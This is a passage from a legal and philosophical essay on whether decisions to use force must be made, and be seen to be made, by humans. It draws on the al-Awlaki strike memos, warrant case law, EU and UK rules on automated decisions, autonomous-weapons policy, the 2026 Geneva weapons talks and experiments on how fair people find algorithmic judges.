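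"Must Force Be Authorised by People, and Be Seen to Be?" suggests that it is almost never a good idea to make a human decision look automatic. People are entitled to know how their world works, and they usually care which humans are judging them. For example, a magistrate should not decide whether to have her former business partner arrested, but he cannot object to her if he thinks a computer is deciding. The closest case to an exception that the paper finds is the unsigned judicial opinion, which a court issues in its own name without saying which judge wrote it, though even then everyone knows that judges decided the case.

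In the careful magistrate's case, a sentence on the form saying who she is and how to challenge her decision would fix the problem. This is harder to fix when the people who made a decision want it to stay hidden.

### The killing of Anwar al-Awlaki

On 30 September 2011 an American drone strike in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki (spelled al-Aulaqi in official documents), a US citizen whom his government regarded as a leader of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula. The missile also killed Samir Khan, another American in the same vehicle. Two weeks later a strike aimed at somebody else killed al-Awlaki's son Abdulrahman, who was 16.

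The public could not see which officials had chosen al-Awlaki, on what evidence or under what rule, though nobody supposed that a computer had chosen him. The choice was therefore a hidden human decision in a looser sense than the magistrate's, but a much more important one.

Government lawyers had considered the killing long before it happened. In February 2010 they concluded that it would not violate the executive order against assassination, in an opinion that the Knight First Amendment Institute has published as *Lethal Operation Against Shaykh Anwar Aulaqi*. David Barron, acting head of the office that advises the executive branch on the law, wrote a fuller memo that July, the Justice Department's *Applicability of Federal Criminal Laws and the Constitution to Contemplated Lethal Operations* (2010). A federal statute makes it a crime for one American to murder another abroad. Barron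 argued that the statute forbids only unlawful killings, so it does not cover officials who kill with proper public authority, much as a speed limit doesn't bind a police officer chasing a criminal.

That left the Constitution. Barron accepted that the Fifth Amendment probably protected al-Awlaki to some degree even in Yemen. To work out how much process the government owed him, he used the balancing test that Supreme Court justices had applied to an American captured in Afghanistan. They had weighed the prisoner's interest against the government's, including the burden of providing more procedure. Barron relied on four conditions:

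- Al-Awlaki's activities posed a continued and imminent threat to Americans.
- The most senior intelligence officers had reviewed the factual basis for the operation.
- Capturing him was not feasible.
- The CIA and the military kept checking whether capture had become possible.

He concluded that if all four held, the Constitution required no further process. He took the facts from the agencies that planned to carry out the killing.

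A later white paper, the Justice Department's *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011), shows how central the human decision was. Its first condition is that "an informed, high-level official" has determined that the target poses an imminent threat. But "imminent" had a broad meaning. The Los Angeles Times' *Memo gives U.S. broad powers to kill Al Qaeda targets* (2013) reported when the paper became public that the official could approve a strike without evidence that the target was planning a specific operation.

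### Due process without a judge

Five months after the killing, Attorney General Holder (2012) defended the policy in a speech to law students, *Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at Northwestern University School of Law*. He said the government could lawfully kill a citizen abroad who was a senior operational leader of al-Qaeda and was planning to kill Americans. The government had to decide after careful review that the citizen posed an imminent threat, capture had to be infeasible, and the attack had to comply with the laws of war. He said a court did not have to approve, because "the Constitution guarantees due process, not judicial process." He argued that officials often had to decide in real time, with expertise and information that only the executive had. He cited reports to Congress as a form of oversight, and said he could not discuss or confirm any particular operation.

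Holder had a point, since *Goldberg* left the decision to officials, and police officers may use deadly force in an emergency without asking a judge. But *Goldberg* required an impartial decision-maker, and the claimants could go to court afterwards. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (2012) replied to Holder by asking what kind of due process there could be without judicial review or "any independent reviewing body". In *In Targeted Killing Speech, Holder Mischaracterizes Debate Over Judicial Review*, the American Civil Liberties Union objected that no court would review the evidence before or after a killing.

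His argument about speed also fits the moment of firing better than the choice of target. Barron finished his long memo more than fourteen months before the strike. Officials may have had only minutes to act once they found al-Awlaki's vehicle, but they had plenty of time to show a judge, in secret if necessary, why they thought they could kill him.

A judge did have the chance to consider the matter while al-Awlaki was alive. His father sued in 2010 to stop the killing, and Judge John Bates dismissed the case as raising a political question, one that courts should leave to the other branches of government. Holder told the students that "a recent court decision makes clear" that the President needs no judicial approval. He did not name the decision, but if he meant Bates's ruling, he overstated it, because Bates had declined to decide that question.

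After the deaths, the families sued individual officials for damages. SCOTUSblog reports that the Justice Department threatened to invoke the state secrets privilege if the judge, Rosemary Collyer, did not dismiss the suit. The ACLU's *Court Dismisses Lawsuit Challenging U.S. Drone Killings of Three Americans* quotes her remark at the hearing that "the executive is not an effective check on the executive". In April 2014 she refused to treat the case as a political question and held that the complaint stated a plausible due process claim on behalf of Anwar al-Awlaki. The claims for Khan and Abdulrahman failed because the government had not targeted them.

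She dismissed the whole case anyway. As Lawfare explains, she found that American law offered no remedy even if the government had violated al-Awlaki's rights. Awarding damages would have required the court to examine national security policy, the chain of command and combat decisions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta*. The Congressional Research Service stresses that she did not hold that al-Awlaki had been entitled to notice or a hearing, only that the claim was strong enough to survive that stage of the case. So neither judge ruled on whether the government's internal review had been enough. Barron's reasoning was still secret at the time. The Los Angeles Times (2014) reported that a redacted version came out in June, after the ACLU and the New York Times had sued for it.

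By the government's account, the killing met the requirement for a human decision, because senior people considered one named man, with legal advice and months to think. Critics still said that he had been denied due process, because the people who judged the evidence belonged to the same branch of government that wanted to kill him, and he had no way to answer them. They would have made the same complaint if a computer had drawn up the case against him. This suggests that having a person decide is not enough. It doesn't prove that a human decision is unnecessary, since the critics had no reason to ask for one when it had already been made.

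Kant's test treats secrecy about the date of the strike differently from secrecy about the legal rule behind it. Announcing the date would have let al-Awlaki escape, so keeping it secret was no more suspicious than hiding the date of a police raid. But Holder outlined the rule to a hall full of students, evidently without thinking that this would defeat its purpose. Some passages of the memo may have revealed intelligence, but that hardly explains why the government fought to keep the rest of the reasoning secret for another two years.

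### Visibility as proof

The weak appearance requirement fails as an account of due process. A false name on a warrant doesn't provide notice, a hearing or an impartial decider, and it makes reasons and appeals worse, because the householder is arguing against a decision that no person made. If staging prevented deaths, a government might have a case for it in an emergency, but it would be a case for overriding due process. The weak version is sensible only as a point about manners, that officials should deliver bad news in person and listen to the reply, whatever made the decision.

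The strict version makes more sense if being seen is a way of proving that a person decided. This is close to Meyerson's reading of "seen" as "observed". A householder cannot observe a magistrate's thinking, so he needs evidence that would be hard to produce if she had never opened the file. Her printed name is poor evidence, because a printer can add it to any document. Written reasons that address the details of the case used to be much better evidence, but software can now write those too. It would be more convincing if the magistrate could answer questions about the case afterwards, or if an independent inspector had checked how she worked.

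Not all of this proof has to concern individual cases. Rawls wanted people to be able to verify that others comply with just principles, which need not mean checking each person. Anyone can tell from the streets whether people mostly obey a rule against litter, without knowing who dropped what. Inspectors could likewise examine a sample of warrants and report how often magistrates had really considered them. This might satisfy the public, although a householder would learn only how likely it was that a magistrate had considered the warrant for his home.

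The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Rawls asked for too much proof. His example is a husband who says his back hurts too much for him to do the washing up. His wife may be unable to tell whether he is doing his fair share, but he still has a duty to do it, and an honest effort is what counts. A magistrate likewise has a duty to read carefully even when nobody can check. A defender of Rawls can answer that people need more assurance when they have more to lose. A family needs more assurance that there was a reason to break down its door than a wife needs about the dishes.

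Visibility may improve a decision as well as prove that a person made it. John Stuart Mill thought that publicity would make people decide, before acting, what they would say "if called to account". A magistrate who expects questions may read more carefully, and an official who expects a court to see his evidence may look harder for its weak points. This benefit requires a real decider who feels the pressure, so it is no argument for staging a decision. It was also the benefit most clearly missing in al-Awlaki's case, where the officials could expect questions from members of Congress and each other, but not from him or anyone acting for him.

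## What present law requires

Police forces and armies already work under rules about who may authorise force. These rules show what states have been willing to accept, but not whether states were right to accept it. English law, for example, once accepted trial by battle. Many of the rules, like *Goldberg*, also date from a time when only people could make such decisions, so a text that mentions only human deciders may not reflect a deliberate choice to exclude machines.

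### Arrest warrants

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution allows a warrant only if there is probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that someone has committed a crime and that the person or place named in the warrant is involved. Since 1948 the Supreme Court has said that "a neutral and detached magistrate" must judge this, rather than a police officer who is competing to catch criminals. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), the Court held that the magistrate need not be a judge or a lawyer.

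Police in Tampa, Florida, had arrested Shadwick for impaired driving on a warrant from a clerk of the municipal court. The city appointed these clerks from a civil service list, and they needed no legal training. Their work was mostly routine, such as receiving traffic fines and preparing the court's records. They could issue arrest warrants for breaches of city ordinances, but not search warrants or warrants for breaches of state law. Shadwick argued that only a judicial officer could give a warrant application the independent review the Constitution required.

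The justices unanimously disagreed. Justice Powell wrote that the Constitution's requirements do "not turn on the labeling of the issuing party". Whoever issues a warrant must be neutral and detached, and capable of deciding whether there is probable cause. The Court found the clerks detached because they worked for the judges and had no connection with the police or prosecutors. It found them capable because nobody had shown that it was too hard for them to tell, from a sworn statement, whether there was reason to suspect someone of drunkenness or trespass, and juries of laypeople decide harder questions. Powell also suggested that an overworked judge might consider an application more hastily than a clerk would.

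So the justices cared much more about independence and competence than about rank. A year earlier, in *Coolidge v. New Hampshire*, they had rejected a search warrant issued by a state's attorney general. He was a far more senior lawyer than anyone in the Tampa clerk's office, but he was also running the investigation. In *Connally v. Georgia* (1977), they objected to a justice of the peace who earned five dollars for each search warrant he issued and nothing for those he refused.

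A program might pass both *Shadwick* tests. If the police had no hand in choosing or configuring it, a court could call it detached, and testing could show how well it recognised probable cause. The justices presumed the clerks were capable because of the nature of their job, and left it to Shadwick to prove otherwise. A court would be unlikely to presume the same of software, so the state would probably have to bring evidence that the program was capable.

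Parts of the opinion could also support excluding software. Powell quoted definitions of a magistrate as a "public civil officer" and a "person clothed with power", and he left open whether a state could give the job to someone entirely outside the judicial branch. But he quoted the definitions to show that the word covered more than lawyers and judges, so it would be odd to rely heavily on them in a dispute about machines. Neither of the qualities the justices required obviously belongs only to humans.

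*Shadwick* does not support an appearance requirement either. The justices considered only whether the city could give clerks the power to issue warrants, not whether this clerk had used it properly. Federal rules do require a judge to sign an arrest warrant, so the warrant looks like a person's decision. But a signature, like a printed name, is weak evidence that the judge read the application.

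Many arrests involve no warrant. Tampa's charter, for example, let the police arrest anyone who broke a city ordinance in front of them. A person still authorises the force, but that person is the arresting officer, whose enthusiasm the warrant rule is meant to restrain. American law therefore lets someone who is not independent authorise force, at least until a judge can look at the case.

English law comes closer to requiring a human mind. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1997), the House of Lords held that an arresting officer who needs reasonable suspicion must personally have it. An order from a superior is not enough by itself. But the officer may rely on what other people report, so a constable could presumably also form a suspicion from a computer's output, given good reasons to believe it. The rule would still forbid a constable to arrest someone merely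 because a program had issued an instruction.

### Decisions by computer

Legislatures have dealt with automated decisions most directly in data protection law. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards.

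The Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR, governs police work. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) notes that the directive places restrictions on the police similar to those in the GDPR. Article 11 forbids solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards, including at least a right to obtain human intervention.

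Suppose a police force wants to let software approve raids on homes. Article 11 forbids this unless a law authorises it, so by default the directive requires a human decision. But a national parliament could pass such a law. That law would have to let the householder ask for a person to intervene, but Article 11 doesn't expressly require the intervention to happen before the raid. Other law might still prevent the raid, such as a constitution that lets only judges issue search warrants.

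Rules like this are common. *The Flaws of Policies* examined 19 passed or proposed policies that restrict or regulate solely automated decisions, and 12 explicitly included a right to human intervention after the decision. Several, including those from Brazil, Québec and Uganda, did not prohibit any solely automated decisions and only required protections for the people affected. Later review works much better for a refused loan, which the bank can still grant, than for the use of force.

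The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an organisation could pay someone to click "approve" all day. European data protection authorities tried to close it in guidance they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidance, human involvement must be meaningful, not just "a token gesture", and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The magistrate who signs every warrant unread has the authority, but her involvement is still token. The guidance therefore sets a stricter standard than Shany and Shereshevsky, who thought a formal power to refuse was enough.

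The EU's Court of Justice went further in the *SCHUFA* case of 2023. A German credit agency calculated how likely people were to repay a loan, and lenders then decided whether to lend. The court held that the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If courts applied the same reasoning to the police directive, a program's output could count as the decision even when a magistrate signed each warrant. But a magistrate who reads every file carefully and nearly always agrees with the program might seem to draw on it as strongly as one who reads nothing. A court would need to know how the magistrate reviewed the files, as well as how often she agreed with the program.

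European law does less to regulate how decisions look. Under the GDPR, an organisation that makes solely automated decisions of this kind must tell people so and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. A bank that put an invented loan officer's name on its computer's decisions would probably breach these duties. An organisation has no matching duty to prove that a person made a decision when one did. The GDPR thus discourages presenting automated decisions as human ones, but it does not adopt the strict appearance requirement. The police directive has no equally explicit duty to disclose automation, although police can more easily justify keeping it secret before a raid than afterwards.

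### Loosening and tightening the rules

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since relaxed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which puts the substance of the European guidance into statute. But the Act permits most solely automated decisions, provided people can find out about them, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

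The Act's separate provisions for the police let them dispense with the usual safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid obstructing an investigation, if a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A constable must still have a reasonable suspicion before making an arrest. But the legislature would hardly have allowed a person to reconsider the decision afterwards if it thought due process always required a person to decide first.

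In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. This would matter more to banks than to the police, who would remain under their own directive.

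The EU's AI Act is stricter about arrests that begin with a system identifying someone at a distance, for example by matching faces on street cameras. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which is more than most human decisions about force require. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate there. The Commission has also proposed delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the two-person rule.

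Canada has a firmer rule for its federal government. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts systems into levels by their likely impact. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. Since 2023, institutions have also had to publish an impact assessment and the findings of a peer review before they launch a system. The public can therefore learn something about how the system works, but not whether the official who made the final decision in a particular case gave it any thought.

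### A decision that nobody made

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether something can be an official decision if nobody has made up their mind. Joseph Pintarich had filed several years of tax returns late. By November 2014 he owed about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel all the interest.

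The request went to Mr Celantano, an officer in Hobart. He had the authority to cancel the interest but wrongly thought he needed a superior's approval for so large a sum. After speaking to Pintarich, he typed some details into a template for bulk letters. A computer used them to generate a letter in the name of a Deputy Commissioner of Taxation, and the tax office sent it without Celantano reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, a figure "inclusive of" estimated interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid in full on the due date.

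Celantano had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the tax office considered the interest, and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. In 2016 the office agreed to cancel only a small part of the interest, and Pintarich went to court. He argued that the office had already decided to cancel nearly all of the interest and had no power to decide again.

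All three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that there had been no decision to cancel the interest. They said a decision needed "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of it. Celantano had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich should pay, but none about the interest. They accepted that this might seem unfair and might make official letters less reliable, but thought the situation was unlikely to arise often.

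Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that decisions usually involve a mental process, but thought this might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and some statutes expressly let computers make decisions for an agency. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct was part of the agency's normal work, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano was doing the job he was paid to do, and nothing in the letter suggested it was a mistake. Kerr saw no reason to treat a template differently from a dictated letter, which the tax office could not have disowned if Celantano had signed it without noticing the typist's error.

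The High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success. The Tax Institute (2018), a blog for Australian tax professionals, called the legal niceties intellectually engaging but "practically of no help" in running a modern tax system.

The majority's test sounds like the human-decision requirement, but here it favoured the government over the citizen. The tax office could avoid being bound by its own letter because no person had thought about what the letter contained. An authority that automates its correspondence might benefit from this, although the majority said the authority would usually need evidence that the letter did not reflect anyone's conclusion.

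Kerr's test relies on appearances, but it protects people from misleading ones, whereas misleading appearances would satisfy the weak appearance requirement. He thought an authority should not be able to send something that looks like a decision and then deny having made one. He did not think that looking like a decision made the letter a good one, and a court could still set it aside if, for instance, the officer had misunderstood the law.

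If software approved a raid and printed a magistrate's name on the warrant, either approach might help the householder. On the majority's reasoning, he could argue that nobody had decided to issue the warrant, so the police had no authority to enter. On Kerr's, the state could not reply that there was no decision to challenge. Both arguments are more useful to someone who wants compensation than to someone who wanted a person to consider his case before the raid.

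*Pintarich* is still fairly weak evidence that the law requires human deciders. Nobody claimed that the computer had assessed Pintarich's request and granted it, only that it had produced standard wording that did not match what the officer intended. The majority also treated their account of a decision as a general statement that might not suit every legal issue, and a statute can provide otherwise. Nor did the case concern force, though officers can eventually be sent to enforce a tax debt.

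### Whether a fair trial implies a human judge

Human rights treaties describe courts in some detail but do not expressly require judges to be human. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". In *Why a Human Court?*, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Górski asks how many of these guarantees a machine could provide.

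Górski finds surprisingly few obstacles to automated courts in present law. They would probably be faster, and they could still sit in public and hear from lawyers. Some scholars say a program cannot be independent, because it depends on its programmers and data. Górski replies that human judges also depend on their education, legal databases and prejudices. Independence means that nobody improperly interferes with the case, and technical safeguards could in principle secure this for a program. He adds that experts can inspect a program's data but not a judge's mind.

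His difficulty is with fairness. The European Court of Human Rights holds that a trial is fair only if the court has "truly 'heard'" the parties, which means that it has properly examined their arguments and evidence. Giving reasons is a separate duty, so a well-written judgment does not prove that the court examined the case. Górski thinks AI "in its current state of development" cannot do this, except in simple matters such as undisputed invoices, and offers three grounds:

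- Judges must apply the law in the light of changing attitudes. In a dispute over harsh criticism, for example, they have to know how much exaggeration society accepts.
- Evidence varies too much between cases for anyone to specify in advance how its parts fit together.
- Courts sometimes have to act when the government or legislature is failing, and at other times to hold back. Judging which is appropriate takes a feel for politics.

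The requirement to hear the parties properly comes from the case law, but the claim that machines cannot meet it is Górski's own, and it is outdated. He assumes that AI applies fixed definitions to closed sets of data, but current language models are not limited in that way and can discuss whether an insult goes beyond what people normally tolerate. Their judgement may still be too poor for a criminal trial, but that is a reason to test them rather than to assume that Article 6 excludes them by definition.

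His point about checks and balances may hold up longer if it rests less on political feeling and more on power. A government that can update the software in every courtroom could change how all its judges decide at once, which it could not easily do with several thousand human judges. But this is again a worry about independence, which Górski thinks safeguards could address.

Article 5 of the Convention gives more support to a human decider where force is concerned. After an arrest, the police must promptly bring the suspect before "a judge or other officer authorised by law to exercise judicial power". In *Schiesser v. Switzerland* (1979) the European Court of Human Rights held that this officer must personally hear the suspect and be able to order release. This comes close to the strict appearance requirement, because the suspect meets the person who decides. But it governs whether the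 state may keep holding someone, not the arrest itself.

Governments have made broader promises in their guidelines on AI. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among the endorsers of a right to a human decision in some form. Together with the other endorsers, they represent most of the world's population. This is impressive agreement among governments that often disagree, but much of it is in ethical guidelines, which courts may not be able to enforce.

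The paper distinguishes three rights: to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, to opt out in favour of a human, and to exclude machines entirely from certain decisions. Contesting a decision to arrest someone comes too late to prevent the force. Opting out would require the police to warn the suspect that they were considering a raid. Only excluding machines would guarantee a human decision beforehand, but it might also stop a magistrate from using software to check her own work. The paper warns that it will become harder to say which decisions are human as people and AI systems work more closely together.

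### Killing, in peace and in war

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined, forbids the arbitrary taking of life. In its General Comment 36 of 2018, the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, raised concerns about autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgement" and about who would be legally responsible for them. It concluded that states should not develop or use such weapons, in war or in peace, unless someone has established that their use complies with the right to life and other international law.

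The word "unless" sets a heavy burden of proof for showing that an autonomous weapon is lawful. If the committee believed that only a human may decide to kill, no test could meet that burden, and the committee could have said so. Someone like Heyns could argue that no weapon will ever meet it, but the comment does not commit the committee to that view. The comment does not itself bind states, but they must take the committee's interpretations seriously.

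Human Rights Watch argues in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that autonomous weapons would threaten the right to life in policing as well as in war, because they could not judge whether force was necessary and proportionate. The report also raises concerns about the rights to assembly, privacy and a remedy. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so the report is better evidence of what critics want than of what states have accepted.

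The best-known national rule is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires the military to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", so the level can vary with the weapon and the situation. An operator need not approve each target. A commander might exercise the required judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use the weapon.

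The directive usually requires senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though it exempts some kinds, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The officials decide whether to have and use a weapon, which Asaro would not count as deciding to kill a particular person. Heller's "meaningful human certification" would require something quite similar to these approvals. The directive does not require anyone to show the public, or the people under attack, who exercised the judgement. It is also a department's policy, not a treaty, so a later administration can change it.

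The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants states to go further, and proposes a treaty that would ban weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and all autonomous weapons that target people directly. In an autonomous weapon, as the ICRC describes it, sensors trigger a strike when they detect something that fits a general "target profile". The user therefore does not choose the specific target, and may not know what it is or exactly when the strike will happen.

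It would permit other autonomous weapons but limit their kinds of target and the area and length of their operations, and confine them to situations without civilians or civilian objects. People would have to supervise the weapons effectively, and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. An autonomous system could still shoot down incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot, but a person would have to choose the target before a weapon was aimed at a human being.

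Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, defended the proposed ban on targeting people partly on ethical grounds and partly because it would protect civilians and soldiers who are out of the fight. The case for protection depends on how badly the weapons perform, and might weaken as they improve. The ethical case might not, but it is a moral argument for changing the law. The ICRC also says that new rules are needed to "supplement the legal framework", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that existing law already contains them all.

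### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States had a chance to start writing such rules at a conference in Geneva, ending on 21 November 2026, to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty has 128 parties and already includes separate protocols on particular weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. During the week, the ICRC called on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force" (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

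The proposal had wide support. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. The legal news service Jurist describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to negotiating" a binding instrument, so the headline may overstate some states' commitment. Even so, most participating governments thought the existing laws of war were not designed for machines that choose targets.

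The United States and Russia opposed a binding mandate. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already governs these weapons. The conference decides by consensus, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out that any single country can therefore block an agreement.

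*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed. Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and relies partly on reports from closed meetings.

| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | To negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with the main terms in brackets and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
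| Friday afternoon | To negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | To negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3.30 a.m. | To "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

By early Saturday the supporters had already given up the promise of a binding treaty. Løvold reports that Russia still objected to the word "negotiate", and that its head of delegation said he had no instructions to accept any negotiations. Under the final text, a group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

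Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots said the mandate had been watered down. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted states to launch negotiations by the end of 2026.

Because of the consensus rule, the result is weak evidence of what most states believe. It does show that no new treaty obligation exists yet, and that two major military powers would not commit to creating one. A state can refuse that commitment without rejecting human judgement. The United States already requires some level of it in its own directive, which it can interpret and revise as it likes, whereas a binding protocol would have given other states a say in how much was enough.

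## What experiments and surveys find

The law leaves governments plenty of room to let machines authorise force, so much may depend on whether the public would accept it. Researchers usually study this with short invented cases, randomly assigning each participant a version in which either a person or a machine decides. Any reliable difference between the groups' answers must then come from that detail. These results bear on the appearance requirement, especially its weak form, but have almost no bearing on whether a person must really decide.

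### A day in robot court

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, gave each of 1,710 Americans one of three stories in which a man called John Smith asks for something and is refused. In the mildest, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In another, police find four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he asks for bail. In the third, he robs a bank with a gun, the frightened teller dies of a heart attack, and he asks for a lighter sentence for manslaughter.

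Some participants read that a human made the decision, and others that an algorithm did. The text described both as highly competent. In some versions, John had a hearing, where he spoke either to the human or to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. The reasoning either followed a flowchart that anyone could check or was too complex to describe simply. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second experiment repeated the bail story with 5,086 people.

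| Change to the story | Effect on fairness rating, first experiment | Effect on fairness rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| People can follow the reasoning | +0.31 | +0.30 |

The gap between human and algorithmic judges is real but not enormous, and the type of case affected scores more than whether the judge was human. An algorithm that gave John the maximum sentence for manslaughter averaged about 4.4, while a human arbitrator who refused him a refund averaged about 3.6. The researchers did not detect a larger gap when the case was about prison than when it was about a camera.

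Hearings and readable reasoning raised ratings of the algorithm about as much as ratings of the human. In the second experiment, the two together added 0.58 points, equal to the gap between the human and the algorithm, so people rated an algorithm that offered both about as highly as a human who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting, and think it might be useful where hearings before a human would cost too much. But a human judge who offered both would still be rated higher. Offsetting would also be harder with a warrant, because the police cannot invite the householder to a hearing before the raid.

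The participants also estimated how accurate and thorough the decider was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a chance to speak. In a statistical analysis, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap, thoroughness for 27 per cent, understanding for 12 per cent, and having a chance to speak for only 2 per cent. If so, Huq could answer much of the public's objection to machine judges with better machines. But the analysis assumes that nothing else shaped both the beliefs and the fairness ratings, and nobody can check that assumption. The participants had also read that the algorithm was very accurate, so many of them evidently did not believe it. People may also disbelieve a government that publishes good test results.

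### How little human involvement is enough

Four years later, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested the arrangement that courts are more likely to adopt, in which a human consults an algorithm but has the final say. Its two experiments, with 7,651 people, again used decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants still thought an algorithm deciding alone was less fair than a human. Adding a human reviewer eliminated the gap, even when the reviewer gave the algorithm's recommendation only minimal scrutiny.

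This finding is a problem for anyone who hopes that public opinion will keep human review thorough. Under European guidance, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, but these participants seem to have been satisfied with little more than that. A magistrate who glanced at each of the 1,000 applications would probably reassure the public about as well as one who read them properly. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that nominal oversight may make a bad algorithm look legitimate.

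The result does not quite justify staging a human decision. Even a brief review involves more than printing a person's name on a decision, and the researchers told participants how little the reviewer did. A seminar abstract from ACLE (2025), a law and economics centre in Amsterdam, describes an earlier draft in which participants read that the judge's review was either thorough or brief. The experiments also did not test how people react to being deceived.

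Human review closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The earlier draft had found a smaller gap among Black participants to begin with. This may be because people who expect less from human judges lose less when a machine replaces them, though other explanations also fit.

An experiment in Germany came closer to the householder's situation, because participants read official letters. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people replies to an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's degree. Some letters had a human signature to show that a person had made the decision. The others had no signature and opened with a statement that the decision was fully automated.

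The researchers also varied the reasons given in the letters. Some letters gave none, some said only that the decision followed the applicable regulations, some stated the general criteria, and the fullest applied those criteria to the person's own case. When the letters gave no reasons about the individual case, people rated the signed ones about half a point fairer on a seven-point scale. When the letters did give such reasons, the difference fell to about 0.2 points and was no longer statistically reliable for the asylum seeker and the student.

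The explanation mattered more than the signature. An automated letter that explained the applicant's own case scored more than half a point higher than a signed letter that gave no explanation. The experiment did not test warrants, but if they work similarly, a magistrate's name would do much less to reassure people once the warrant set out the evidence.

But the sentence about applicable regulations, which gave applicants no information, also raised ratings by 0.3 or 0.4 points. In the student's case, when a human had signed the letter, it raised them as much as a real explanation did. An authority can apparently raise perceived fairness with a line of boilerplate, which is a good reason to be careful about treating it as a goal.

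People do not always prefer human deciders. Henning and Langenbach cite earlier studies in which people favoured automation in traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) varied the amount of human involvement in several settings, including predictive policing, the use of algorithms to forecast crime. More human oversight can raise perceived fairness in such settings. Predictive policing is about as close as the fairness experiments come to the use of force, but a forecast that sends a patrol to a street does not itself authorise force.

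### Whether people want procedure only to catch mistakes

If people want human involvement only because humans catch errors, they should want it less when the machine makes few of them. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this with 1,919 American job seekers. Each saw eight pairs of imaginary systems for screening applications and chose the one in each pair they would rather face. Each system was described as wrongly rejecting 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. The researchers varied the systems' other features independently, so they could measure how much each feature raised a system's chance of being chosen.

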